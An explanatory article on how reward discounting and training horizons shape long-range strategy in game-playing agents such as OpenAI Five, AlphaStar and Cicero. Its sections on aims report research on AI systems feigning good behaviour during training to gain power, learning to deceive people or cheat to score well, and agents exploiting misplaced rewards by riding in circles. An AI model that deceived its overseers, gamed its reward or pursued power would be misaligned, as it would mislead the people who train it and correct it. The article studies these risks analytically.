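# Long-range strategy from short reward horizons in game-playing agents

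## What a reward horizon is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Most such training gives a reward less weight the later it arrives. The reward horizon is how far into the future rewards still carry substantial weight.

At the start of one 2018 training run of OpenAI Five, an agent for the video game Dota 2, rewards lost half their weight with every 46 seconds of delay. A match lasts about 45 minutes, yet the agent's developer, OpenAI (2018), reported that the agent gave up quick gains for a stronger position later. Whether a short horizon in training limits how far ahead an agent's strategy can reach depends partly on the facts and partly on what "horizon" means.

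### Three games

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five makes some 20,000 decisions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). Heroes collect gold and spend it on items that make them stronger, so a team that earns little early in the match tends to have weaker heroes in later battles.

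StarCraft II is usually played one against one, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Games last roughly ten minutes, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the paper on DeepMind's agent AlphaStar. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, and their early spending on workers, buildings and research determines which army they can build later.

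Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever holds 18 wins outright. Players negotiate in private and then submit their orders simultaneously. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Meta's agent Cicero, which played online games against time limits. These games stopped after the game year 1908, lasting at most sixteen rounds of negotiation and movement and under two hours. Captured centres support more units, which can take more centres, so early captures compound. Equal forces block each other, so a player who has lost every ally's trust makes little progress.

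### How the agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each possible action. OpenAI Five's policy is a neural network, and one possible action is for a hero to attack a nearby enemy tower. Training attaches rewards to events in the game. OpenAI Five received shaped reward, which adds rewards for intermediate events such as kills and gold to the reward for winning, whereas an agent with sparse reward is rewarded only for the final result. An episode is one complete match, and the agent receives no reward after it ends. The agent gathers experience through self-play, against current or past copies of itself.

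Alongside the policy, the network learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation. The estimate should be high when the tower is nearly down and three enemy heroes are dead. Bootstrapping trains this estimate on the estimate for a later situation, so the learner doesn't have to wait for the end of the match. For example, the value at minute 20 moves towards the value at minute 21. Over many such corrections, information about a distant result can reach much earlier moments.

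### From discount factor to seconds

The discount factor, γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. If r₁ is the reward that follows the next action, r₂ the one after it, and so on, training aims to maximise the expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an infinite sum of rewards may diverge, which is one reason to discount them. A match ends, so its rewards have a finite sum even without discounting, and designers can turn discounting off by setting γ to 1.

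Berner and colleagues convert γ into game time with the formula

H = T/(1 − γ)

where T is the time per step. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so H is their total expressed in seconds. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) supplies a more intuitive reading: discounting suits a process that may stop at any step with probability 1 − γ, like a robot that can break down. On that reading H is the average time before the breakdown.

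The half-life is the delay after which a reward counts half as much as one received now. Setting γⁿ equal to ½ gives n = ln ½ / ln γ steps, which is about 0.69 H when γ is close to 1.

OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so T was 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.998, the starting value in that 2018 run, H is 0.133/0.002, or about 67 seconds, and the half-life is about 46 seconds. Rewards further away than this still count, but less and less. A reward 67 seconds away has 37% of its full weight, one five minutes away has about 1%, and a win 40 minutes away has less than a quadrillionth.

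The same setting gives different horizons under different conventions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines an effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight, which for this kind of discounting is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For this agent, ε = ½ gives the half-life of 46 seconds again, while ε = 0.01 gives a little over five minutes. The length of a step matters just as much. Applying γ = 0.998 once per turn of Diplomacy would give a horizon of 500 turns, but Cicero's games lasted at most sixteen.

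The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a fork in a path. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, so its discounted return is 50γ − 50γ². This is close to zero when γ is very small, because the 50 is heavily discounted, and when γ is near 1, because the later loss nearly cancels the gain. The best policy takes the right branch only for intermediate values of γ.

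Discounting would affect even an agent rewarded only for winning. With a half-life of 46 seconds, winning 46 seconds sooner is worth as much as doubling the chance of winning, which is a poor trade-off in a 45-minute match. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar +1 for a win and −1 for a loss "without a discount", so that training would reflect the real goal. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* states that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. This result does not establish whether Dota 2 needs a horizon longer than about a minute.

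### Five meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use the word for at least five quantities. In OpenAI Five they ranged from nothing at all to the whole match.

| Quantity | What it measures | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | How fast a reward loses weight with delay | H of about a minute early in training, longer later |
| Update window | The stretch of play from which one learning update comes | Samples of 16 steps, about 2 seconds, cut from 34-second segments |
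| Episode length | One complete run of the task | About 45 minutes |
| Search depth | How many moves or turns the agent simulates before acting | None |
| Reward delay | The time between an action and the event that earns reward | Seconds for many kills, up to a whole match for the win |

The update window is separate from the discount, though the two are easy to confuse. Rewards after the end of a two-second sample still count, because the value function estimates them. Berner and colleagues used short segments for practical reasons. At first they waited for matches to finish before training on them, but by then the data could be several hours old and the resulting updates "were often useless or destructive".

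Search depth applies to agents that simulate moves before making one. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes planners that consider only move sequences of a fixed length W instead of looking ahead to the end. The paper's bound on the experience needed to learn a task this way grows exponentially with W, which helps explain why designers keep search short. The paper also cites earlier work in which the best discount for planning differs from the one used to judge the result.

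In the planning literature, "horizon" often means episode length. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, for example, uses it for the fixed number of stages over which an agent is evaluated. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that in work on language-model agents, "time horizon" can also mean the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that an agent completes at a fixed success rate such as 50%. This measures what a finished system can do and gives no direct information about how it was trained. The same survey warns that writers on memory confuse episodes with sessions, so "long-term" sometimes means beyond a single episode and sometimes beyond a single session.

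Cicero shows how much these quantities can differ, because its search is about as short as possible but its value estimates extend to the end of the game. When it weighs a set of orders, it simulates only the current turn, then applies a value function that predicts each player's final score from the resulting board. It can therefore prefer an attack that wins nothing in 1902 if the attack leads to a position that the value function associates with a high score in 1908.

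### What would count as strategic reach

None of these five quantities measures how far ahead an agent's play extends, which has to be measured from its behaviour. Strategic reach is how long before a payoff an agent's behaviour starts working towards it. Suppose a team gives up gold at minute 10 to hold ground from which it takes a tower at minute 15. If it gave up the gold to make taking the tower possible, its reach is at least five minutes. The agent does not need to predict the tower internally. A habit that training reinforced because it led to towers also counts, although it might fail in situations that training never covered.

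Sacrifice is the strongest sign of a long horizon, since an agent that only took the best immediate reward would not make one. OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five grouped its heroes to attack towers when they could have been collecting gold, and that it repeatedly gave up its own safe side of the map to control the enemy's. The company took the first behavior as support for its belief that the system "is truly optimizing over a long horizon". But a sacrifice has to be judged against everything the agent is rewarded for. If a tower falls within a minute and brings shaped reward, giving up some gold to attack it may be the better choice even over a short horizon.

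A second sign is preparation, meaning actions that have little use except for what they make possible later. Building an air force in StarCraft II takes a precise sequence of steps, and Vinyals and colleagues note that an agent accustomed to ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them naively. If an agent completes the sequence and then uses the aircraft well, it has taken early steps that were not worthwhile on their own. However, it may have copied the sequence from human games rather than worked it out itself.

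On its own, consistency across a match is weaker evidence of planning. An agent that keeps to one approach for 40 minutes may be following a plan, or it may have a fixed habit it would follow whatever the opponent did. Consistency is stronger evidence when the agent adapts its moves to circumstances but keeps the same goal, as when a Diplomacy player reroutes an attack after losing a fleet but keeps working with the same ally towards the same supply centres.

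### Acting far ahead and wanting distant things

Strategic reach is an ability, and an agent can have it without having aims that concern the distant future. The difference is clearest at the end of an episode. An agent trained on Dota 2 might start working toward the fall of the enemy's ancient half an hour in advance, but its training doesn't reward it for anything that happens after the game ends.

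The length of a training episode does not settle what a model will want. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training in order to gain power, argues that training on longer episodes does not directly push a model to care about distant galaxies trillions of years from now. It tentatively suggests, however, that fairly long episodes make a goal reaching beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice in reasoning about long-term consequences and predicts them better. The study separately considers developers using short episodes to try to produce a model that pursues long-term goals.

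The discount factor sets how training weighs rewards over time, but it does not establish how far ahead a trained agent's aims extend. The trained network may not contain an aim that fades on the same schedule, or any aim at all. Evidence that an agent prepared for a fight ten minutes away is evidence about what it can do within a match. Testing whether it would pursue anything beyond the match would require a situation where its actions had consequences beyond the match.

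## Three views on whether a short training horizon limits strategy

Researchers have drawn three conclusions, mostly from game-playing agents, about whether a short training horizon limits strategy. Some think it does, so long-range play needs new methods or longer training. Others think ordinary methods can produce strategies that reach well beyond the horizon if the training scale is large enough. A third group attributes the agents' long-range play to help from their designers, such as hand-written rewards, human games, scripts or search.

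### The horizon is a limit

In August 2017, an early OpenAI program went undefeated against several professionals in a one-against-one version of Dota 2. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2017) argued that the full game was still out of reach. Irpan could imagine an agent learning to control one character precisely, the skill that matters most in one-against-one play, but wrote that reinforcement learning systems "tend to lack" long-term strategy and that both Dota 2 and StarCraft would need new ideas.

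When OpenAI announced OpenAI Five in 2018, it wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that long horizons would require fundamentally new advances. OpenAI had a reason to stress how unexpected its success was, but Irpan had made the same prediction ten months earlier. Ruder, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, also noted that people had expected both OpenAI Five's training algorithm and its type of network to struggle to connect events far apart in time.

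OpenAI's example of a new advance was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent can choose whole routines as well as single actions. An agent that chose only among 30-second routines, such as "attack the middle tower", would make 90 decisions in a match instead of OpenAI Five's 20,000. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) explains that such routines guide exploration and let an agent learn from less experience. It cites earlier work in which hierarchy helped an agent explore a setting where feedback was rare and delayed.

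The argument for a limit can be put in four steps:

1. An agent learns a strategy only if training connects its early actions to later reward.
2. In a long game this connection is weak. Most single actions make little difference, discounting shrinks distant rewards, and random exploration rarely hits on a long sequence that works.
3. Ordinary algorithms choose one small action at a time and have no built-in way to treat a long sequence as a single choice.
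4. So an ordinary algorithm with a short horizon will produce an agent that is good at short-range play and poor at strategy.

Well-known work before 2018 used horizons much shorter than a Dota 2 match. OpenAI Five used the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). According to OpenAI, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second, and the longest in the paper on Rainbow, an agent for Atari games, was 4.4 seconds. These figures help explain why a 45-minute game looked so daunting, though they don't show that longer horizons would have failed.

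If a short training horizon limits strategy, an agent should choose nearby rewards over conflicting distant ones, and its strategy should extend further ahead when developers lengthen the horizon. Some spectators thought they saw the first effect in a match where an OpenAI bot kept using its strongest ability at the wrong time. A member of OpenAI's team told the online magazine The Outline that many people were already concluding that bots would never trade short-term gains for long-term wins. The team member said one strange behaviour was a poor basis for that conclusion, because bots improve by playing themselves on an enormous scale.

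OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported that its agent lost two games at the main Dota 2 tournament after keeping a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. We would expect this pattern from an agent that can't plan for the end of a game, but the losses have other possible explanations. The opponents were much better than earlier ones, and the last major restriction on the rules had been removed.

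### The same view applied to aims

A more recent argument concerns the goals AI systems will develop. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, made it in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and stressed that the opinions were personal. The interviewer asked why Shah did not expect these goals to be catastrophic. Others expect catastrophic goals partly because they think inaccurate human feedback could accidentally teach AI systems to deceive people. Shah agreed that this could happen fairly easily, but did not think it would lead by default to an AI system trying to take over the world.

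Shah's argument starts from the length of training tasks. He expects developers to run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", not a year. Interviewer Robert Wiblin's written introduction to the episode gives only a week at most "for now". Shah's default prediction is that a system trained this way will learn to get a high score by the end of the task, cheating where that works. Taking over the world makes sense only for a system whose goals extend much further. So even if training rewards deception on short tasks, the most likely result is a system that deceives people to score well on those tasks.

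Shah acknowledged that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. Shah thought no argument ruled this out, and so considered it plausible and worth working to prevent, but did not think it should be expected by default. Shah responded similarly to existing cases of models cheating to earn reward, saying that they fit the prediction of short-term reward-seeking and are not yet examples of a capable system pursuing an ambitious goal.

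"Horizon" here means the length of an episode. A system trained on week-long tasks might not discount rewards within the week. Shah's conclusion also allows for a great deal of strategy, since a system that optimizes only for a high score on Friday may still need to start preparing on Monday.

### Reach outruns the horizon

OpenAI concluded in 2018 that researchers "haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit". It added two conditions: developers must run the algorithms at sufficient scale and give them a reasonable way of exploring. The argument behind this verdict has three parts:

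1. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up gold and other quick gains to control more of the map, as professional teams do.
2. It learned to do so with PPO, choosing one small action at a time, without hierarchy, search or records of human games.
3. So an ordinary algorithm can produce long-term strategy, and the advances that researchers had thought necessary were not.

OpenAI's best example was OpenAI Five giving up its own safe side of the map in exchange for the enemy's. Professionals had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said he had learned it after eight years of play. Since OpenAI Five trained against itself, it could not have copied the idea from human matches. This is good evidence that it discovered the strategy, but weaker evidence of a long horizon, because a strategy that takes people years to find can still bring an advantage within a few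 minutes.

OpenAI repeated its conclusion after OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. It said it had expected to need sophisticated ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, but "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale" (OpenAI, 2019). By then the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself over ten months. Berner and colleagues also say they scaled up existing techniques, with the system learning from about two million frames of play every two seconds.

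OpenAI claimed that existing algorithms could handle a long horizon, and it considered OpenAI Five's horizon long by the standards of earlier work. The claim that strategy reaches beyond the horizon is stronger, and it rests on comparing the agent's half-life, at most five minutes in the 2018 run, with a 45-minute match.

Raiman and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained the agent to play games of up to an hour while computing each learning update from only about two seconds of play. This is a strong reason to think that strategy can extend beyond the update window, but it does not show that strategy can extend beyond the reward horizon, which was far longer. They conclude more broadly that, "contrary to prior belief", the agent developed goals and internal representations of longer manoeuvres even though nobody had built a hierarchy into its actions.

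On this view, an agent should prepare for payoffs several half-lives away, and more training with the same algorithm should keep improving its strategy. OpenAI's agent lost in August 2018 but won in April 2019, which OpenAI attributed mainly to using eight times more computing power for training. The later version won 99.9% of games against the earlier one, although OpenAI noted that playing on the current version of the game favoured the newer agent. A higher win rate also doesn't show which skill improved, because an agent that fights better in each battle will win more often even if it looks no further ahead.

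### The reach came from the designers

The AlphaStar team offered a less flattering description of OpenAI Five. Vinyals and colleagues noted that its developers had used handcrafted rewards, simplified some rules, restricted the choice of heroes and hard-coded parts of the agent's play. They were distinguishing a rival system from their own and did not discuss horizons. But if designers supplied so much, they may also have supplied the foresight:

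1. Designers often know what pays off late in a game, and they can build that knowledge into rewards, training data, scripts or search.
2. With this help, an agent can play a long game well even if it has learned only short-range connections.
3. So good play over a whole match does not show that training on a short horizon produces long-range strategy.

Shaped reward is the clearest case. OpenAI Five's rewards consisted mostly of measures that human players use to judge how they are doing. If designers immediately reward an agent for earning wealth because they know that wealth helps win later battles, the agent can seem to be preparing for a battle twenty minutes away when it is only collecting the immediate reward.

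OpenAI described several other kinds of help in 2018. Its staff wrote lists of items for heroes to buy and skills for them to learn, and the program chose among these lists at random. The courier, which carries items to heroes, followed rules from an older scripted bot. During training, the program also assigned heroes to random lanes, the main paths between the two bases, and penalised them for leaving those lanes before a random point in the game. This made the agent try many ways of spreading its heroes across the map, including the strategy that impressed Blitz, so it may have needed less luck to find that strategy. The blog post *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) called OpenAI's mixture of shaped rewards, random starting conditions and fixed item choices "a bit hacky", though it did not blame the company for doing what worked.

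The choice of heroes before a match affects everything that follows. Irpan (2019) explains that the version of OpenAI Five from the 2018 tournament period evaluated the win rate of every possible combination of heroes, then picked the next hero that left the opponent least to exploit. A pool of 17 heroes gives 9,801,792 combinations, few enough for a computer to check exhaustively. This can't account for all of OpenAI Five's strength, because a third party chose the line-ups at The International and OpenAI still described both games as close.

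AlphaStar relied on human games, which Vinyals and colleagues found "critical" to its performance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, argued in a November 2022 essay that Cicero owed much of its success to hand-crafting. Its designers divided it into specialised modules before training began. They drew on 125,300 human games, including 40,400 with dialogue, and on thousands of expert judgements of message quality. They also created data sets to correct particular faults, such as miscounting what was on the board.

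Marcus concluded that machine learning may prove most valuable inside highly structured systems, and that Cicero's success did not support simply building bigger models. OpenAI drew nearly the opposite lesson from Dota 2. But much of the hand-crafting Marcus described concerns language, so the essay is less relevant to how Cicero came to make moves that paid off years later in the game.

OpenAI had some evidence that an agent could learn with less reward shaping. In 2017, Irpan had thought it barely possible that a bot could learn one-against-one Dota 2 from wins and losses alone. When OpenAI tried this, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and remained weaker than the best version trained with shaped reward, but it still reached the level of semi-professional players. In a two-against-two version, an agent learned to block its own side's soldiers to slow their advance, a standard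 tactic for which OpenAI had previously used a special reward. Both results come from smaller versions of the game, which demand less strategy than a match between teams of five.

If an agent's long-range strategy comes from help its designers built in, an agent without that help should fail to develop such strategy even with much more training. An agent that relies on the help should also do badly when the game changes in ways the help did not cover. Marcus guessed that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch to play on a different map or under different rules. Its designers would first have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games.

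### Where the views disagree

Five questions divide the three views:

1. **How short were the horizons?** OpenAI raised the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes during the run that it described in 2018. Someone who believes in a limit can therefore say that OpenAI Five's strategy came from a fairly long horizon. AlphaStar's undiscounted reward and Cicero's estimate of the final score both covered the whole game. Shah's week of training is longer than any of these games.

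2. **Where did the strategy come from?** Shaped rewards and human games would speed up learning even if an agent could eventually do without them, so a drop in performance after removing them does not settle the matter. What counts is whether long-range strategy returns with enough extra training. There may also be less strategy to explain than people assume. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* suggests that precise control, plus good responses to "a few dozen tactical and strategic patterns", might be enough to beat professionals.

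3. **Did the agents plan?** The same post distinguishes having plans from planning. OpenAI Five can follow a plan, it argues, but the training process did the planning, much as evolution equips animals with behaviour that they don't understand. It predicted that the public would find strange strategies to beat the bot, and its author then learned that amateurs had already done this to the one-against-one version. Raiman and colleagues, by contrast, report signs in OpenAI Five's memory that it planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

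4. **Does the result carry beyond games?** OpenAI conceded that its method needs amounts of experience that can be impractical outside a game or simulation, though it had also used the method to train a robotic hand in simulation and then run it on a real one. OpenAI Five adapted to substantial updates of Dota 2 with further training, and it could play alongside human teammates without any training for that. Neither result shows what would happen in a setting where nobody can replay the task millions of times.

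5. **Is the claim about ability or aims?** OpenAI's evidence concerns what an agent can do within a match, while Shah's argument concerns what a system will want once training is over. Both could be right. But if practice in long-term reasoning makes goals beyond the episode more likely, as *Scheming AIs* tentatively suggests, greater strategic ability would weaken Shah's reassurance.

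## How distant consequences reach a learner with a short horizon

Bootstrapping can carry information about a late reward back to much earlier moves. Discounting weakens this signal, so designers often compensate by adding intermediate rewards.

### How news of a late reward travels backwards

The basic method for training a value function is the temporal-difference update, which Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Sutton's work of 1988. Suppose an agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then corrects its estimate for s:

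V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in brackets is the gap between the new estimate of s's value, based on the reward and the next state, and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α is the fraction of that gap that one update closes.

An example game has four states, A, B, C and D, which always occur in that order. Leaving D ends the game and earns 10 points, the only reward. All estimates start at 0, α is ½, γ is 1, and the agent updates each state's estimate as it leaves that state.

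| Games played | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 6.88 | 9.38 |
| 12 | 9.27 | 9.81 | 9.97 | 10.00 |

In the first game only D's estimate changes. It is 10 too low, and the update closes half of that gap, raising it to 5. In the second game the agent earns nothing on leaving C, but it arrives in D, which it now values at 5, so C's estimate rises to 2.5. A's estimate first rises in the fourth game, and with enough games all four estimates approach 10. With γ = 0.9, the estimates for A through D would instead settle at 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10.

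Each update here spans at most one step, yet A's estimate comes to reflect a reward that arrives three steps after the agent leaves A. In the same way, OpenAI Five could learn from two-second samples with a reward horizon of minutes. The length of the update window affects how quickly a later reward influences the estimates for earlier states, and γ determines how much the reward counts in those estimates.

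The same gap can also train the policy. If an action takes the agent from a state it values at 3 to one it values at 6, the gap is positive, and training makes that action more likely before any reward arrives. Berner and colleagues used a version that smooths these gaps over many successive steps.

A drawback of this method is that each estimate is based on another estimate, so errors carry over from one to the next. Suppose that every estimate in the chain ends up half a point above the figure it is based on. D is then 10.5, C is 11, B is 11.5 and A is 12, so the error grows from half a point at D to two points at A.

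*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports a test of this problem using two versions of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action. One version relied on an estimate after every step, while the other added up the actual rewards from several steps before using an estimate. The one-step version made larger errors and struggled on a long task under every setting tried, though the paper leaves open the possibility that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might succeed. Bootstrapping can therefore connect distant events, but it becomes less reliable as it depends on more successive estimates.

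### What survives a one-minute half-life

Suppose rewards lose half their weight with every minute of delay. A Dota 2 team can spend the next minute raiding, which earns 1 point at once and nothing later, or attacking a tower that guards the road to the enemy base. Attacking the tower leads to a win worth 10 points ten minutes from now.

| Event | Reward | Delay | Weight | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
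| Raid | 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| Fall of the tower, if it earns reward | 2.5 | 1 minute | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| Win | 10 | 10 minutes | 1/1,024 | About 0.01 |

If only the raid and the win earn points, the agent raids, because the raid is worth 1 and the win, after discounting, is worth 0.01. If the raid earns nothing, the agent attacks the tower, because the win is still worth 0.01. A discounted win keeps some value, so an agent with no competing rewards can learn to pursue it.

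In practice a small value is hard to detect. If luck in nearby fights shifts the total by about a point from game to game, an agent needs tens of thousands of games to tell a difference of 0.01 from chance. No realistic amount of play would be enough to detect the value of a win 40 minutes away.

Now suppose the designers give 2.5 points when the tower falls. The attack is then worth 1.25 points, more than the raid. Rewards for later towers can lead the team to attack each one in turn until it reaches the enemy's ancient. The team carries out a ten-minute strategy, although each choice is rewarded within about a minute.

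In this example the agent attacks the tower for the tower's own reward. The win adds only 0.01 to the attack's value, and whoever decided to reward towers had already worked out that destroying one helps win the game ten minutes later. This supports the view that designers supplied the agents' foresight. But designers don't have to reward every step towards a win. If kills earn reward, and better items, which gold buys, lead to kills within a minute or so, the value function will come to assign gold a high value even if gold itself earns no reward.

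A longer half-life would also lead the agent to choose the tower. With a half-life of just over three minutes, the win outweighs the raid even if the tower earns no reward. Someone who sees an agent choose the tower therefore needs to know the rewards and the discount to tell whether a reward for the tower or a longer half-life explains the choice.

### When the marker is missing or in the wrong place

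A chain of short steps leads to a win only if the rewards along the way mark the right steps. Without the tower reward, the agent goes back to raiding and never starts down the road. If the designers mistakenly give 2.5 points for a different tower that leads nowhere, the agent attacks that one instead. After discounting, missing the win lowers its return by only 0.01 points, so losing does little to correct the mistake. Without discounting, attacking the decoy would mean losing 10 points to gain 2.5, and the agent could learn to ignore it.

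A long horizon does not help if the agent can collect a misplaced reward again and again. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of seminar slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a small example without discounting. Each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back together earn 1 point, so an agent that repeats them forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

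Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a subtler failure, in which a designer rewards an agent for keeping a bicycle upright because it must balance to reach the goal. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do better by riding in circles and collecting the balancing reward.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without creating such traps. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough score of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is

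F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to their theorem, every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over a game that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on where the game started and cannot favour one policy over another. In Klassen's bicycle example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, each step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but each step back loses 3. Going forward and back now loses 2 points.

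The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The γ in the formula must be the one that the agent uses for its rewards.
- If the task never ends, the potential must stay within fixed limits, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.
- If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state, after which there are no more rewards.
- If episodes end after a limited time, all final states must have a potential of zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to Grześ (2017). Without it, a designer who gave defeat a potential of 5 would be paying the agent to lose.

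*Robusta* (2021) sets out the theorem's converse in full. If an extra reward does not have this form, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it. Other kinds of shaping may be harmless in a particular game, but a designer who knows nothing about the game can't rely on them.

Under the theorem, the policy that is best under the agent's own discount stays best, and for an agent with a half-life of one minute, that policy is to raid. Suppose the designers assign a potential of 2.5 to the position after the tower falls, and treat each minute as one step with γ = ½. The attack earns 1.25 points at first. The formula then subtracts points for each later minute the agent holds a position with a high potential, and these discounted subtractions add up to exactly 1.25. The raid is therefore still better, with a value of 1 compared with 0.01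 for the attack.

The plain 2.5-point reward for the tower changes the agent's choice only because it breaks the rule for safe shaping. Safe shaping can help an agent find the behaviour that is already best under its discounted objective, but it cannot make that objective give more weight to distant rewards.

Designers can get round this by using a higher discount factor for the potential than for the agent's own rewards. If they knew the true long-run value of every position, they could add it to the immediate reward, and even an agent with γ = 0 would play the whole game perfectly. The foresight would come from those values, much as Cicero's single-turn search relies on a value function that covers the rest of the game.

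Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. With good starting estimates, the agent in the four-state chain would not have to wait for information about later rewards to reach A. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the speed of learning depends on the potential chosen, even though the best policy does not.

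Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the theorem still holds if the potential changes during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any extra reward into a potential-based one. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the optimal policy, and they suggested reducing the extra reward to zero by the end of training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

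### Why a shorter horizon can improve learning

A short horizon can help an agent as well as limit it. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent with little data can do better if it plans with a shorter horizon, even when its performance is judged over the long term.

The task has a discount factor, γ_eval, which determines how well a policy scores. The agent plans with a separate discount factor, γ. It doesn't know how its actions change the world, so it estimates this from n samples of each action in each state, then picks the policy that looks best under its estimate.

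Planning far ahead risks overfitting, which means choosing a policy because it suits accidents in the data. A distant reward depends on a long series of estimated events, so a far-sighted planner has more ways to be misled. Jiang and colleagues quantify this by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. When the discount factor γ is 0, only one policy qualifies, barring ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward. The count never falls as γ rises. For a task with 10 states and 2 actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

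Their main result limits how much worse the chosen policy can be than the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

(γ_eval − γ)R / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n]

where R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first part is the cost of short-sightedness, and it vanishes when γ equals γ_eval. The second part is the cost of bad data. It grows with γ and shrinks as n rises, so the best γ is often somewhere in between and moves up as data accumulates.

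The bound is very loose. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first part alone allows a loss of 90R, although no policy can earn more than 100R. The pattern matters more than the numbers, and it also appeared in experiments on 1,000 random tasks, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Agents with few samples did best with γ well below 0.99, and the best γ rose with the number of samples.

Amit and colleagues found that, for the temporal-difference update, lowering the discount is mathematically the same as keeping the original discount, rescaling the rewards and learning rate, and penalising the square of each value estimate. A short horizon therefore discourages extreme estimates. In their tests on small grids, this helped most when data was scarce and covered the states evenly. In *POMRL* (2022), the best planning horizon was longer when the agent had more data or better prior knowledge.

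These results give a reason to begin training with a short horizon and lengthen it later, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five. However, the proofs by Jiang and colleagues concern planning from a fixed set of data, while OpenAI Five kept generating new games.

Lowering the discount factor also can't help if it shrinks the only reward to almost nothing. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering it is not feasible when a task is long and its rewards are sparse. According to *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024), a handful of states can be enough to make a task require a very high discount factor. In such a task, a short-sighted agent could make most decisions correctly and still fail at a few crucial ones.

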